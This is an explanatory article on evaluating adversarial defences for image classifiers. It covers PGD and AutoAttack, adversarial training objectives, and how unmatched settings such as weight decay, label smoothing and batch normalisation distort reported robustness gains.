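# Label smoothing, batch normalisation and fair comparison of adversarial defences

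## What a comparison of adversarial defences measures

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. The model is usually an image classifier, and the alteration changes every pixel by an amount that a person would hardly notice. An adversarial defence is a method, usually a way of training, meant to make such inputs rarer. Researchers judge a new defence by comparing the defended model's accuracy under attack with that of a baseline model trained with an older defence.

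That margin also depends on any differences between the two models' training recipes. A training recipe is every setting apart from the defence itself, including the optimiser, the weight decay (a penalty on large weights), the treatment of labels and when training stops. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) describes "a crisis of comparability" among variants of adversarial training that use less compute, because readers cannot tell whether a reported gain comes from a better algorithm or from more favourable conditions.

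### Adversarial examples and threat models

A classifier gives each of K classes a score, the logit, and predicts the class with the highest one. For an input x that the classifier gets right, with true class y, the threat model is the set of inputs that an attacker may substitute for x. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines this set as all valid images z within distance ε of x. Any z in the set that the classifier assigns to a class other than y is an adversarial example.

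The most common distance is L-infinity, the largest change to any single pixel value. At ε = 8/255, the attacker may change every pixel at once, each by up to 8 on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, so a pixel at 100 may end anywhere from 92 to 108. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, adopt this simplified limit because it suits benchmarks, but they expect real attackers to use changes that no such limit describes well.

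A threat model also covers what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the architecture, the weights and the details of the defence, and so can compute gradients. Papers define "black-box" differently. Kannan and colleagues use it for an attacker who knows nothing about the model and cannot query it, while Croce and Hein use it for attacks that query the model's scores but do not use its gradients.

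### Robust accuracy as an upper bound

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a named attack. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) distinguishes robust accuracy from the attack success rate, which is the share of originally correctly classified inputs that the attack makes the model misclassify. A model with 80% clean accuracy and 40% robust accuracy therefore has a 60% error rate under attack but a 50% attack success rate.

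Robust accuracy depends on both the model and the attack used to test it. An adversarial example proves that the model is vulnerable at that input, but an attack may fail to find one that exists, and the input is then counted as a success for the defence. The reported figure is therefore an upper bound on accuracy under the worst possible attack, and a stronger attack can only lower it towards the true value. Certified defences come with a proof, sometimes a probabilistic one, that no allowed change to a given input alters the prediction. The defences in this comparison are empirical, so attacks provide the only evidence for them.

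Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the true robust error into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of clean inputs the model gets wrong. Boundary error is the share it gets right but that lie within ε of a decision boundary, so an allowed change can push them across. A training setting can raise robust accuracy by lowering either error. A recipe that merely classifies more clean images correctly will look more robust if enough of those extra images lie more than ε from a boundary.

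### How PGD searches

Most attacks search for a nearby misclassified input indirectly, by raising the model's loss as far as possible within the limits of the threat model. The loss is normally cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the true class. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) established the standard form of projected gradient descent (PGD), which works as follows.

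1. Start at x, or at a random point within ε of it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels.
3. Move every pixel by a fixed step s in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Project the result back into the threat model, which for L-infinity means clipping each pixel to within ε of its original value and to the valid brightness range.
5. Repeat from step 2.

In symbols, with Π for the projection and θ for the model's weights:

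x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + s · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x(t), y)) ]

PGD-10 takes ten steps and PGD-1000 takes a thousand, but the strength of the attack also depends on the step size and the number of random restarts. For example, *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) uses PGD-10 with steps of 2/255 and five restarts to evaluate models, but no restarts to train them.

Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find much higher losses than PGD does. Croce and Hein criticise standard PGD for using a fixed step size, not adjusting to the number of steps left, and not adjusting when the loss stops rising. Its use of cross-entropy is another weakness, explained below under gradient masking.

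### How AutoAttack searches

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein built to remove the need for tuning, runs four attacks with fixed settings.

- **APGD-CE** is PGD on the cross-entropy loss with an automatic step size. The first step is 2ε. At set checkpoints the algorithm halves the step if fewer than 75% of the recent moves raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled since the last checkpoint at an unchanged step size. After halving, it resumes from the best point so far.
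- **Targeted APGD-DLR** uses the same search with another loss, the difference of logits ratio, and tries to push the input into each of nine wrong classes in turn.
- **FAB-T** looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction, also towards nine target classes, instead of for the highest loss within ε.
- **Square Attack** makes random changes and keeps those that help. It sees only the model's scores, uses no gradients, and has 5,000 queries per image.

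The three gradient-based attacks take 100 iterations per run. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it, so robust accuracy under AutoAttack can't be higher than under its strongest attack alone, and it is lower whenever another attack succeeds on an image where the strongest one fails. Croce and Hein propose AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences and explicitly say it is not the ultimate attack. Pan and Yao still treated it as a widely adopted standard in 2026. It gives only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, though usually a tighter one than PGD with default settings.

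### The objectives of PGD-AT, TRADES and ALP

Adversarial training with PGD (PGD-AT) puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues write its objective as

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where S is the set of allowed changes and E the average over the data. The inner maximisation is an attack on the current model. The outer minimisation trains the weights on whatever the attack found. In practice each batch goes through a few PGD steps and the optimiser then updates the weights on the altered images, with their original labels.

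TRADES, the method of Zhang and colleagues, trains on clean images and adds a penalty for predictions that change nearby:

min over f of E[ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over x′ of L(f(x), f(x′)) ]

Here f gives class probabilities, L is cross-entropy and x′ ranges over the threat model. The first term trains the model to classify clean inputs correctly, and the second pushes the decision boundary away from them. A larger 1/λ puts more weight on robustness. Unlike the inner search in PGD-AT, this one looks for the x′ whose prediction differs most from the prediction at x, regardless of the label. At x′ = x the difference is at its minimum and the gradient is zero, so the algorithm starts the search from x plus a little Gaussian noise.

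Adversarial logit pairing (ALP), a defence whose reported gains later became a matter of dispute, compares logits instead of probabilities. For a batch M of m clean images xᵢ and their adversarial versions x̃ᵢ, Kannan and colleagues minimise

J(M, θ) + λ · (1/m) · Σᵢ D(f(xᵢ), f(x̃ᵢ))

where f now gives logits, D is an L2 penalty on the distance between them, and J is the ordinary adversarial training loss, including any weight decay. The coefficient λ multiplies the penalty here, whereas in TRADES it divides it. ALP also takes its adversarial images from a standard attack on the label loss, not from a search for disagreement.

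Kannan and colleagues compute J on a mixture of clean and adversarial images, while Mądry and colleagues train on adversarial images alone. Comparing ALP with plain PGD-AT therefore confounds the effect of the logit penalty with the effect of including clean images. Kannan and colleagues avoid this by using a baseline trained on the same mixture, but a later paper that compares their result with a different baseline may not.

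### Label smoothing and batch normalisation

Szegedy and colleagues introduced label smoothing in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) to stop classifiers from becoming overconfident. An ordinary training target y puts probability 1 on the true class and 0 on the rest. In the notation of Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, the smoothed target is

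y_LS = (1 − α)y + α/K

With ten classes and a smoothing fraction of α = 0.1, the true class gets a target of 0.91 and each other class gets 0.01. Training then favours a fixed, finite gap between the true class's logit and the others. Szegedy and colleagues write the smoothing fraction as ε, but in work on attacks ε is the size of the perturbation.

The same α has different effects in different training objectives, so two papers that both report "label smoothing 0.1" have not necessarily made the same change. PGD-AT has a single loss term, which uses the label. If the training attack also uses the smoothed target, smoothing also changes the images the model trains on. In TRADES, smoothing changes only the first loss term, because the robustness penalty contains no label.

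Batch normalisation (BN) is a layer that rescales a network's internal features. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, define it for a single feature x as

x̂ = (x − μ) / √(σ² + κ), followed by γx̂ + β

where μ and σ² are a mean and a variance, κ is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and the network learns γ and β. In train mode, μ and σ² come from the current batch. In eval mode they are fixed values that the layer has stored, typically running averages from training.

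The distinction between train and eval mode matters under attack because, in train mode, batch normalisation makes the output for one image depend on the other images in its batch. Perturbing one image therefore shifts the statistics for all of them. In eval mode, each image goes through a fixed linear rescaling that doesn't depend on the rest of the batch. Adversarial training runs the network both to craft the adversarial images and to update the weights, and the programmer can set the mode separately for each. The choice is often recorded only in the code, not in the paper.

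### Apparent robustness

A training detail can raise robust accuracy by making the attack fail, even if the model is no harder to fool. This is called gradient masking. The model's gradients stop being useful for finding adversarial examples, although the examples still exist. According to *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022), masking is a matter of degree. It can also be unintentional. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) includes such cases and notes that models with masked gradients often remain vulnerable to attacks that use no gradients. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner distinguish gradients that are missing or wrong, gradients that depend on randomness at test time, and gradients that vanish or explode.

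Croce and Hein give an example that needs almost no machinery. Multiply all of a classifier's logits by a large constant. The highest logit stays the highest, so every prediction is the same as before, and so is every adversarial example. But the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

(p_y − 1)∇z_y + Σ pᵢ∇zᵢ, summing over the wrong classes i

where z are the logits and p the probabilities. As the logits grow, p_y approaches 1 on correctly classified inputs, all the other pᵢ approach 0, and the computer eventually rounds the whole expression to zero. The sign of zero is zero, so PGD stays where it started and reports a robust image. The loss in APGD-DLR avoids this by dividing one difference of logits by another:

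DLR = −(z_y − highest other logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

A common factor cancels in the ratio, and so does a common shift. The targeted version has a slightly different numerator and denominator but keeps both properties. This removes one way masking can occur, but others remain, and no fixed list of tests can rule them all out. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini and colleagues describe the items on their own evaluation checklist as "neither necessary nor sufficient".

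### Misattributed robustness

A training detail can also make the model genuinely harder to fool, while the paper credits the gain to something else. If a new defence is trained with a better weight decay than its baseline, the resulting model may resist every attack anyone can devise, and the claim about the defence would still be wrong. Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, complained that inconsistent training pipelines made it hard to tell which elements produce robust models. Pang and colleagues call such settings "overlooked confounders".

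Some notation helps to keep the two errors apart. Let W(d, r) be the accuracy, under the worst possible attack, of a model trained with defence d and recipe r. Let G(d, r) be the amount by which the attack in use overstates it, which is never negative. If the new defence has recipe r₁ and the baseline r₀, the reported margin is the sum of three differences:

- W(new, r₁) − W(base, r₁), the effect of the defence under the same recipe
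- W(base, r₁) − W(base, r₀), the effect of the recipe on the baseline
- G(new, r₁) − G(base, r₀), the difference in how badly the attack fails

The comparison is meant to measure only the effect of the defence. In an invented example, the baseline's true robust accuracy is 48%. The new recipe alone would raise it to 49%, and adding the new defence raises it to 49.5%. The attack overstates the baseline's accuracy by 2 points and the new model's by 4, so the reported accuracies are 50% and 53.5%. The defence contributed half a point of that 3.5-point margin.

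The two problems also need different remedies. A stronger attack shrinks G but doesn't change the effect of the training recipe, so a margin that survives AutoAttack can still come from weight decay. Using the same recipe for both models removes that effect, but the attack may still work better on one model than the other, since the defence itself may mask gradients. Label smoothing could cause both problems, which is why Pang and colleagues list it as a useful trick but also ask for careful evaluation wherever it is used.

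### Which way the error runs

If only the new defence has a detail that raises the reported figure, the comparison overstates the defence's gain. If only the baseline has it, the comparison understates the gain and may even reverse its sign. With the same invented numbers and a perfect attack, a baseline that alone gets the better recipe scores 49%. If the defence adds half a point to the old recipe's 48%, the new model scores 48.5%, and a defence that works appears to do harm. Pang and colleagues warn that this can happen when benchmarks use released code unchanged, because improper settings can hide effective methods.

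For a detail that lowers the figure, both directions are reversed. When several details are unmatched, the errors may add up or cancel, so finding the net direction requires knowing the size of each error.

Even a fully matched comparison measures a defence's effect under only one training recipe, and the effect may differ under another. Pan and Yao apply label smoothing and weight averaging to every method in their benchmark and conclude that neither gives any method an advantage over the others. That is strictly true only if each setting helps every method by the same amount. For example, a defence that already keeps logits small might gain less from label smoothing than one that does not. It could then rank lower in a benchmark that applies label smoothing to every method than in one that does not use it.

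## Finding the settings that differ between a defence and its baseline

Auditing a published comparison means listing the training settings of the new defence and its baseline side by side and marking each one that differs. Pang and colleagues compiled such a list in 2020 for 21 methods of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. For weight decay, four methods used 0.0001, nine used 0.0002 and eight used 0.0005. Batch sizes ranged from 32 to 256 images, and training lengths from 30 to 300 epochs (passes over the training data). Most methods started with a learning rate (the size of the optimiser's steps) of 0.1, but others used values from 0.01 to 0.3.

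Several recent papers use similar settings but aren't fully comparable. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) and *Robust Alignment* (2026) both follow Pang and colleagues in training for 110 epochs, but switch to 200 for comparisons with the best published methods. This makes those comparisons fairer, but a reader can't compare figures from a 110-epoch table with figures from a 200-epoch table. *Beyond Activation Alignment* (2026) also uses 110 epochs and a weight decay of 0.0005, but its batch size is 256 instead of 128, and its learning rate drops at epochs 55, 75 and 90 instead of 100 and 105.

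Some mismatches are deliberate. *SORA* (2026), which proposes a fast form of adversarial training, uses one fixed set of settings for its own method and, where available, the original authors' tuned settings for the baselines. This probably favours the baselines, so a win for the new method is more convincing.

### Reading the paper against the code

A paper rarely lists every setting, and Pang and colleagues had to retrieve some by hand from released code. According to *Position* (2026), an essay on reproducibility in machine learning, page limits lead researchers to leave details in the code, and it is not uncommon for the code to differ from the paper's description. Sometimes the public code also lacks a processing step used to produce the reported results.

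The TRADES paper describes a schedule of 100 epochs. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, noticed that the released code stops after 76, one epoch after the first drop in the learning rate. When they ran all 100 epochs, the checkpoint just after that drop was the most robust. Later papers can also introduce errors. Rice and colleagues describe the TRADES network as 28 layers deep, while Pang and colleagues list it with 34.

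*ReproBridge* (2026), an audit of machine-learning papers in general, has a procedure that suits this task. AI agents extracted what a paper required independently of the code, then looked for the matching part of the code. The audit distinguishes three findings:

- a contradiction, such as a learning rate of 0.0001 in the paper and 0.001 in the code
- a missing implementation, where no code does what the paper describes
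- underspecification, where the paper gives no value

The agents only read the files, so a contradiction in their records is a possible cause of a wrong result, but it doesn't show how large the error is.

An audit of a defence needs this procedure for both models, and it also has to establish where the baseline's figure came from. The figure may have been copied, measured on a downloaded model, or measured on a baseline retrained for the new paper. The training settings in the new paper's code apply to the baseline only if it was retrained. The checklist below lists the settings to record for each model.

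| Setting | What to record |
|---|---|
| Optimiser | Type, momentum and initial learning rate |
| Learning-rate schedule | Shape, epochs at which the rate drops, final rate, total epochs |
| Batch size | Number of images, and any rule that scales the learning rate with it |
| Weight decay | Value, formula and the parameters it covers |
| Label smoothing | α, formula, and whether the training attack also uses smoothed labels |
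| Batch normalisation | Train or eval mode, separately for crafting images and updating weights |
| Training attack | Loss, starting point, number and size of steps, any early exit |
| Perturbation limit | Exact ε and its units, in training and in testing |
| Stopping rule | Fixed last epoch, or best checkpoint |
| Checkpoint choice | The images and the attack used to choose it, and the number of runs |
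| Weight averaging | Whether the tested weights are a running average, and its decay rate |

### Differences hidden in notation

Many papers on CIFAR-10 use an attack limit of ε = 8/255, which is about 0.03137 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The original TRADES work uses ε = 0.031, or 7.9/255, which is 1.2% smaller. Code may also state ε in pixel units. The training command in *Bag of Tricks for AT*, the code that Pang and colleagues released, sets it to 8. A smaller limit cannot lower a given model's true robust accuracy. When Pang and colleagues retrained TRADES five times at each limit, its accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 54.28% at 0.031 and 53.94% at 8/255. That gap is little more than the variation between runs, but smaller gaps separated neighbouring entries in the AutoAttack ranking they reproduce.

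Label smoothing has two common formulas. The one given earlier spreads α over all K classes, so with α = 0.1 and ten classes the true class keeps 0.91 and each of the others gets 0.01. The alternative divides α among the wrong classes only, which leaves 0.90 for the true class and 0.0111 for each of the others. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the target, so the ideal gap between the true logit and the others is ln(0.91/0.01) = 4.51 with the first formula and ln(0.90/0.0111) = 4.39 with the second. The first formula with α = 0.111 gives the same target as the second with α = 0.1.

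Sometimes the printed formula can't be right. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) gives the smoothed target as (1 − γ)y + γ**1**. If **1** is a vector of ones, the target adds up to 1.9 instead of 1 for γ = 0.1 and ten classes, so the code presumably divides γ by the number of classes. The formulas do show another setting on the checklist: the training attack uses the original labels, and only the weight update uses the smoothed ones.

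Other settings have the same problem:

- **Weight decay.** A penalty of λ‖w‖² adds 2λw to the gradient, while (λ/2)‖w‖² adds λw, so the same λ can be twice as strong in one program as in another. Rice and colleagues add that a proper penalty leaves out the bias terms and the batch-normalisation parameters, which some code includes.
- **Learning-rate scaling.** A common rule raises the learning rate in proportion to the batch size. Pang and colleagues start from 0.1 at 128 images, and Gowal and colleagues from 0.1 at 256. For a batch of 512, the rule therefore gives 0.4 in one paper and 0.2 in the other.
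- **The TRADES coefficient.** *Robust Alignment* reports λ = 6 for TRADES. This is presumably the multiplier on the robustness penalty, which Zhang and colleagues write as 1/λ. Anyone who put λ = 6 into the original formula would make the penalty 36 times too weak.

### Weight decay

Weight decay is easy to overlook because it can change robust accuracy a lot without changing clean accuracy. Pang and colleagues used PGD-AT to train WRN-34-10, a wide residual network with 34 layers and a width factor of 10, with each of the three weight decay values from their survey. The results are percentages of test images classified correctly.

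| Weight decay | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85.87 | 49.45 | 46.43 |
| 0.0002 | 86.14 | 52.08 | 48.72 |
| 0.0005 | 86.07 | 56.60 | 52.19 |

Going from 0.0001 to 0.0005 adds 7.15 points under PGD-10 and 5.76 under AutoAttack. Most of the gain remains under AutoAttack, the stronger attack, so it is probably real robustness.

Overfitting is part of the explanation. With a smaller weight decay, the model learns faster at first, but its robust accuracy on test images also starts to fall sooner. To test whether this timing explained the whole difference, Pang and colleagues lowered the learning rate at epochs 40 and 45, just before the models with the two smaller values began to overfit. Those models then matched the clean accuracy of the model trained with a weight decay of 0.0005 but were still less robust. Cross-sections of the decision boundary around sample images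 suggest that this is because the boundary lies further from the images when weight decay is 0.0005. In Zhang and colleagues' terms, weight decay lowers the boundary error but barely changes the natural error, so similar clean accuracy doesn't show that two models were trained with the same weight decay.

The size of the effect depends on the rest of the training setup. Gowal and colleagues used a 28-layer network of the same width and measured 50.72% robust accuracy with a weight decay of 0.0001 and 50.80% with 0.0005, under an attack about as strong as AutoAttack. Robustness clearly suffered only at the extremes, falling to 45.74% with no weight decay and to 47.61% with 0.005. Both teams kept the best checkpoint from each run, so early stopping can't explain the disagreement. Their networks, schedules and training lengths differ, and neither team tested which of these differences matters.

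Pang and colleagues found that raising the weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005 added 3.47 points under AutoAttack for PGD-AT, but only 1.07 and 1.42 points for two faster methods, which they trained for 15 and 24 epochs. Because the effect varies by method, an auditor who wants to correct a published margin has to retrain one of the models with the other's weight decay rather than subtract a standard amount.

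Raising the weight decay can improve accuracy under one kind of attack and reduce it under another. In *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025), increasing it from 0.000004 to 0.0005 reduced one model's accuracy from 41% to 0% under transfer attacks, which reuse adversarial examples made for another model. Under attacks that query the model itself, accuracy rose from 26% to 28%.

### Optimiser, learning rate and batch size

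Most work in this field uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum. When Pang and colleagues replaced it with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, accuracy under AutoAttack on WRN-34-10 fell from 52.19% to 46.52%. With AdamW, a version that applies weight decay separately from the gradient, it fell to 45.79%. They used a learning rate of 0.0001 for both and kept the stepwise schedule, so a better-tuned Adam might reduce accuracy less. Variants of SGD stayed within about half a percentage point of the standard version.

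Batch size matters mainly through the learning rate. The figures below, from the same paper, show accuracy under PGD-10 with the learning rate either fixed at 0.1 or scaled in proportion to batch size.

| Batch size | WRN-34-10, fixed rate | WRN-34-10, scaled rate | ResNet-18, fixed rate | ResNet-18, scaled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 54.69 | 54.86 | 51.31 | 52.48 |
| 128 | 56.60 | 56.60 | 53.58 | 53.58 |
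| 256 | 52.90 | 56.09 | 52.20 | 52.52 |
| 512 | 50.17 | 55.49 | 50.69 | 53.36 |

A batch of 512 without rescaling lowers WRN-34-10's accuracy by more than six points, and rescaling restores most of the loss. On ResNet-18, a smaller network, the drop is less than half as large. Pang and colleagues report no AutoAttack results for this experiment, so some of the difference could come from how well PGD-10 works on each model. Gowal and colleagues used stronger attacks and their own scaling rule, and found a spread of only about one point between batches of 128 and 1,024.

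The shape of the learning-rate schedule also matters. In Gowal and colleagues' experiments, robust accuracy was 50.80% when the learning rate dropped in two steps and 47.49% when it fell along a cosine curve. They note that the stepwise schedule had been tuned for years, and better versions of the others may exist. Warm-up, which gradually raises the learning rate or ε at the start of training, is less urgent to check in an audit because it changed accuracy under AutoAttack by less than half a percentage point in Pang and colleagues' tests.

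### Stopping rule and checkpoint choice

In adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images often peaks soon after the first drop in the learning rate and then declines, even as the training loss keeps falling. Rice and colleagues call this robust overfitting. Their PGD-AT model reached 56.8% accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack at its best checkpoint and 48.6% at the end of training. TRADES fell from 55.0% to 49.4%. Comparing one model's best checkpoint with another's last can therefore produce a gap of several points even if the defences are equally good. Among the defences surveyed by Pang and colleagues, only TRADES and that of Rice and colleagues used early stopping.

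A paper may also choose the checkpoint by its accuracy on the test set, which leaks test information into the model. With a ResNet-18, Rice and colleagues got 53.1% accuracy when they chose the checkpoint using 1,000 images held out from the training set, and 53.3% when they chose it using the test set. Choosing on the test set is bad practice, but it raised accuracy by only 0.2 points in that experiment. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) reports results at both the best and the final epoch for every method, so readers can at least compare methods under the same checkpoint rule.

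The attack used to choose the checkpoint also matters. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) describes training runs in which accuracy was far higher under PGD-10 than under AutoAttack, while other runs with identical settings showed no such gap. Most of the gap came from Square Attack, which uses no gradients, and this is a sign of gradient masking. The problem was more common with smaller batches, larger learning rates and a weaker robustness penalty. Selecting checkpoints by their accuracy under PGD-10 could therefore favour those whose robustness PGD-10 overestimates.

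Early stopping can also refer to the training attack. Some methods stop the PGD search on an image as soon as it succeeds, or a few steps later. When Pang and colleagues tested one such rule on WRN-34-10, clean accuracy rose from 86.07% to 88.29%, while accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 56.60% to 56.06%. Accuracy under AutoAttack fell further, from 52.19% to 50.19%. A comparison that relied on PGD-10 would have suggested that the rule improved clean accuracy with almost no loss of robustness.

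### The reversed ranking of TRADES and PGD-AT

Three papers from 2019 and 2020 disagreed about whether TRADES or PGD-AT, the two best-known forms of adversarial training, was better. Zhang and colleagues introduced TRADES in 2019 and reported better results than for PGD-AT. In 2020, Rice and colleagues reported 57.7% for PGD-AT with early stopping, compared with the 56.6% published for TRADES under the same kind of 20-step attack. Later that year, Gowal and colleagues trained both with the same settings and again found TRADES better, by 51.91% to 50.80%.

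In a conference talk, Pang and colleagues traced the disagreement to weight decay. Zhang and colleagues compared two models trained with a weight decay of 0.0002, and Gowal and colleagues compared two trained with 0.0005. Rice and colleagues compared a PGD-AT model trained with 0.0005 against a TRADES model trained with 0.0002. However, weight decay can't explain the whole disagreement. The released TRADES code stops training early, while Mądry and colleagues trained PGD-AT for 200 epochs without early stopping, so early stopping probably contributed to the original lead of TRADES.

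Pang and colleagues retrained both methods on WRN-34-10, so we can remove the mismatches one at a time. All figures below are accuracies under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255.

1. With its original weight decay of 0.0002 and batch normalisation in eval mode while crafting training images, TRADES scores 51.54%. PGD-AT with the settings of Rice and colleagues, 0.0005 and train mode, scores 52.19%. TRADES trails by 0.65 points.
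2. Switching TRADES to train mode lowers it to 50.94%, and it now trails by 1.25 points.
3. Raising its weight decay to 0.0005 as well lifts it to 53.83%. Both settings now match, and TRADES leads by 1.64 points.

TRADES also leads under other shared settings. With 0.0005 and eval mode for both defences, TRADES scores 53.80% and PGD-AT 51.93%. With 0.0002 and train mode for both, the scores are 50.94% and 48.72%. When the settings are mismatched in the other direction, TRADES with 0.0005 and eval mode beats PGD-AT with 0.0002 and train mode by 5.08 points. In these comparisons alone, the gap between the two defences under the same attack ranges from 1.25 points in favour of PGD-AT to 5.08 points in favour of TRADES.

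Most of these figures come from single training runs. The standard deviation between runs was 0.10 points for five TRADES models trained by Pang and colleagues and 0.23 points for ten PGD-AT models trained by Gowal and colleagues. The matched leads of 1.64 to 2.22 points are well above both, but the reversed result of 0.65 points is less secure. One mismatch probably remains in the matched comparison, because the TRADES code starts its training attack from Gaussian noise, while the code of Rice and colleagues starts from a uniformly random point. TRADES's lead also comes with lower clean accuracy. With the settings of step 3, it classifies 84.04% of unmodified images correctly, compared with 86.07% for PGD-AT.

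### An unmatched baseline in a 2026 benchmark

The same kind of reversal can occur in a benchmark built to prevent it. Pan and Yao state that they apply weight averaging, which tests a running average of the weights instead of the final ones, to every method. But their results list PGD-AT and PGD-AT with weight averaging separately, so the plain version apparently lacks it. On CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, the plain version scores 44.33% and the averaged version 50.49%. LIET, a faster method that Pan and Yao helped to develop, scores 49.99%, which is 5.66 points above plain PGD-AT but half a point below the averaged version.

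If LIET was trained with averaging, as the stated settings imply, the PGD-AT row with averaging is its matched baseline. But averaging may not explain the whole 6.16-point gap between the two PGD-AT rows. Gowal and colleagues gained at most 1.51 points from averaging with PGD-AT, so either averaging helps much more under Pan and Yao's recipe or the two rows also differ in some other setting. Readers can check this in the benchmark's published configuration files.

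## Testing whether label smoothing only defeats weak attacks

Label smoothing can distort a comparison more than any setting in the checklist, because it can raise measured robust accuracy by tens of points without making the model harder to fool. The effect is easiest to study in models trained only on clean images, where adversarial training can't contribute any robustness. Early results on these models disagreed. *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks* (Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat, 2017) found that smoothing made a small network for handwritten digits easier to fool with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a single-step attack. *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reported 75% accuracy under PGD for a CIFAR-10 model trained with smoothed labels and no adversarial examples, compared with 51% for an adversarially trained model.

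### The margin that smoothing sets

Write Mᵢ = z_y − zᵢ for the margin between the logit of the true class and the logit of wrong class i. With ordinary labels, the cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + Σ e^(−Mᵢ)), summed over the K − 1 wrong classes. It falls as the margins grow and never reaches a minimum, so training keeps pushing the margins up, though ever more weakly. Fu and colleagues show that smoothing adds one term:

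L = (α/K) · Σ Mᵢ + ln(1 + Σ e^(−Mᵢ))

The added term penalises every unit of margin by α/K. Differentiating with respect to one margin gives

∂L/∂Mᵢ = α/K − e^(−Mᵢ) / (1 + Σ e^(−Mⱼ))

The fraction on the right is the model's probability for class i, so the loss is lowest when every wrong class has probability α/K. All the margins then have the same value m, and solving for it gives

m = ln((K(1 − α) + α) / α)

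For ten classes, the table compares this optimum with the approximate logit ranges that Fu and colleagues measured.

| α | Optimal margin | Measured logit range | Width of range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none (unbounded) | −5.00 to 15 | 20.00 |
| 0.1 | 4.51 | −0.55 to 4.5 | 5.05 |
| 0.5 | 2.40 | −0.30 to 2.2 | 2.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | −0.08 to 0.7 | 0.78 |

The widths are slightly larger than the optimal margins, as expected for a range that covers many images. Summers and Dinneen (2019), in *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods*, provide a second check. They divide the smoothed fraction among the wrong classes only. A fraction of 0.75 leaves a target of 0.25 for the true class and 0.083 for each of the others, so the optimal margin is ln 3, or 1.10. They measured a range of about 1.2, compared with about 20 without smoothing.

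### Why smaller logits cannot stop an attack

The derivation predicts the size of the logits well, but their size alone has no bearing on robustness, since rescaling all the logits together leaves every adversarial example in place. Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, use an approximation that makes this explicit. If the logits were linear functions of the image, the smallest L-infinity change that turns class y into class j would be

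ε_L = (z_y − zⱼ) / ‖∇z_y − ∇zⱼ‖₁

Dividing the logits by six divides both the numerator of ε_L (the logit gap) and its denominator (the gradient gap) by six, so ε_L stays the same. On MNIST, the handwritten-digit dataset, Shafahi and colleagues found that smoothing alone shrank the gradient gap, but it also shrank the logit gap sharply, and robustness fell slightly. *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* (2019) reaches a more favourable conclusion from a similar formula that has a fixed 1 in the numerator. With that formula, smaller gradients look like robustness even when the logit gap shrinks just as much.

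The linear formula is only a rough guide. For an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, it predicts 54.97% accuracy, close to the 56.22% that Shafahi and colleagues measured under FGSM. For the equivalent MNIST model, it predicts 56.73%, but the measured accuracy was 95.25%.

PGD is almost as insensitive to scale, because it uses only the sign of the gradient. Scale still matters slightly with cross-entropy, whose gradient is a sum of the differences ∇zᵢ − ∇z_y, each weighted by the probability of wrong class i. When the logits are small, these probabilities are nearly equal, so the attack pushes towards all the wrong classes instead of concentrating on the closest one. The margin loss, which is the highest wrong logit minus the true logit, doesn't have this problem. But when Fu and colleagues switched PGD-20 from cross-entropy to the margin loss, accuracy fell only slightly, from 74.83% to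 74.10%.

Vanishing gradients can't explain the failure either. Zantedeschi and colleagues measured the average size of the loss gradient on test images and found that smoothing raised it from 0.0609 to 0.2289. This is probably because an ordinary model gives the true class a probability near 1, where the cross-entropy gradient almost disappears, while their smoothed target is 0.9. So smoothing must also change how the logits vary with the image, in a way that sends PGD in the wrong direction.

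### Results under stronger attacks

Fu and colleagues trained WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10 with several values of α. Accuracy under PGD-20 became substantial above α = 0.3 and peaked at 0.9, so they used 0.9 in their main tests. The table gives accuracy in per cent at ε = 8/255, with two adversarially trained models for comparison.

| Attack | Smoothing only | PGD-AT | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.74 | 86.83 | 84.92 |
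| FGSM | 67.17 | 56.88 | 64.87 |
| PGD-10 | 64.01 | 52.32 | 56.12 |
| PGD-20 | 74.83 | 51.24 | 55.09 |
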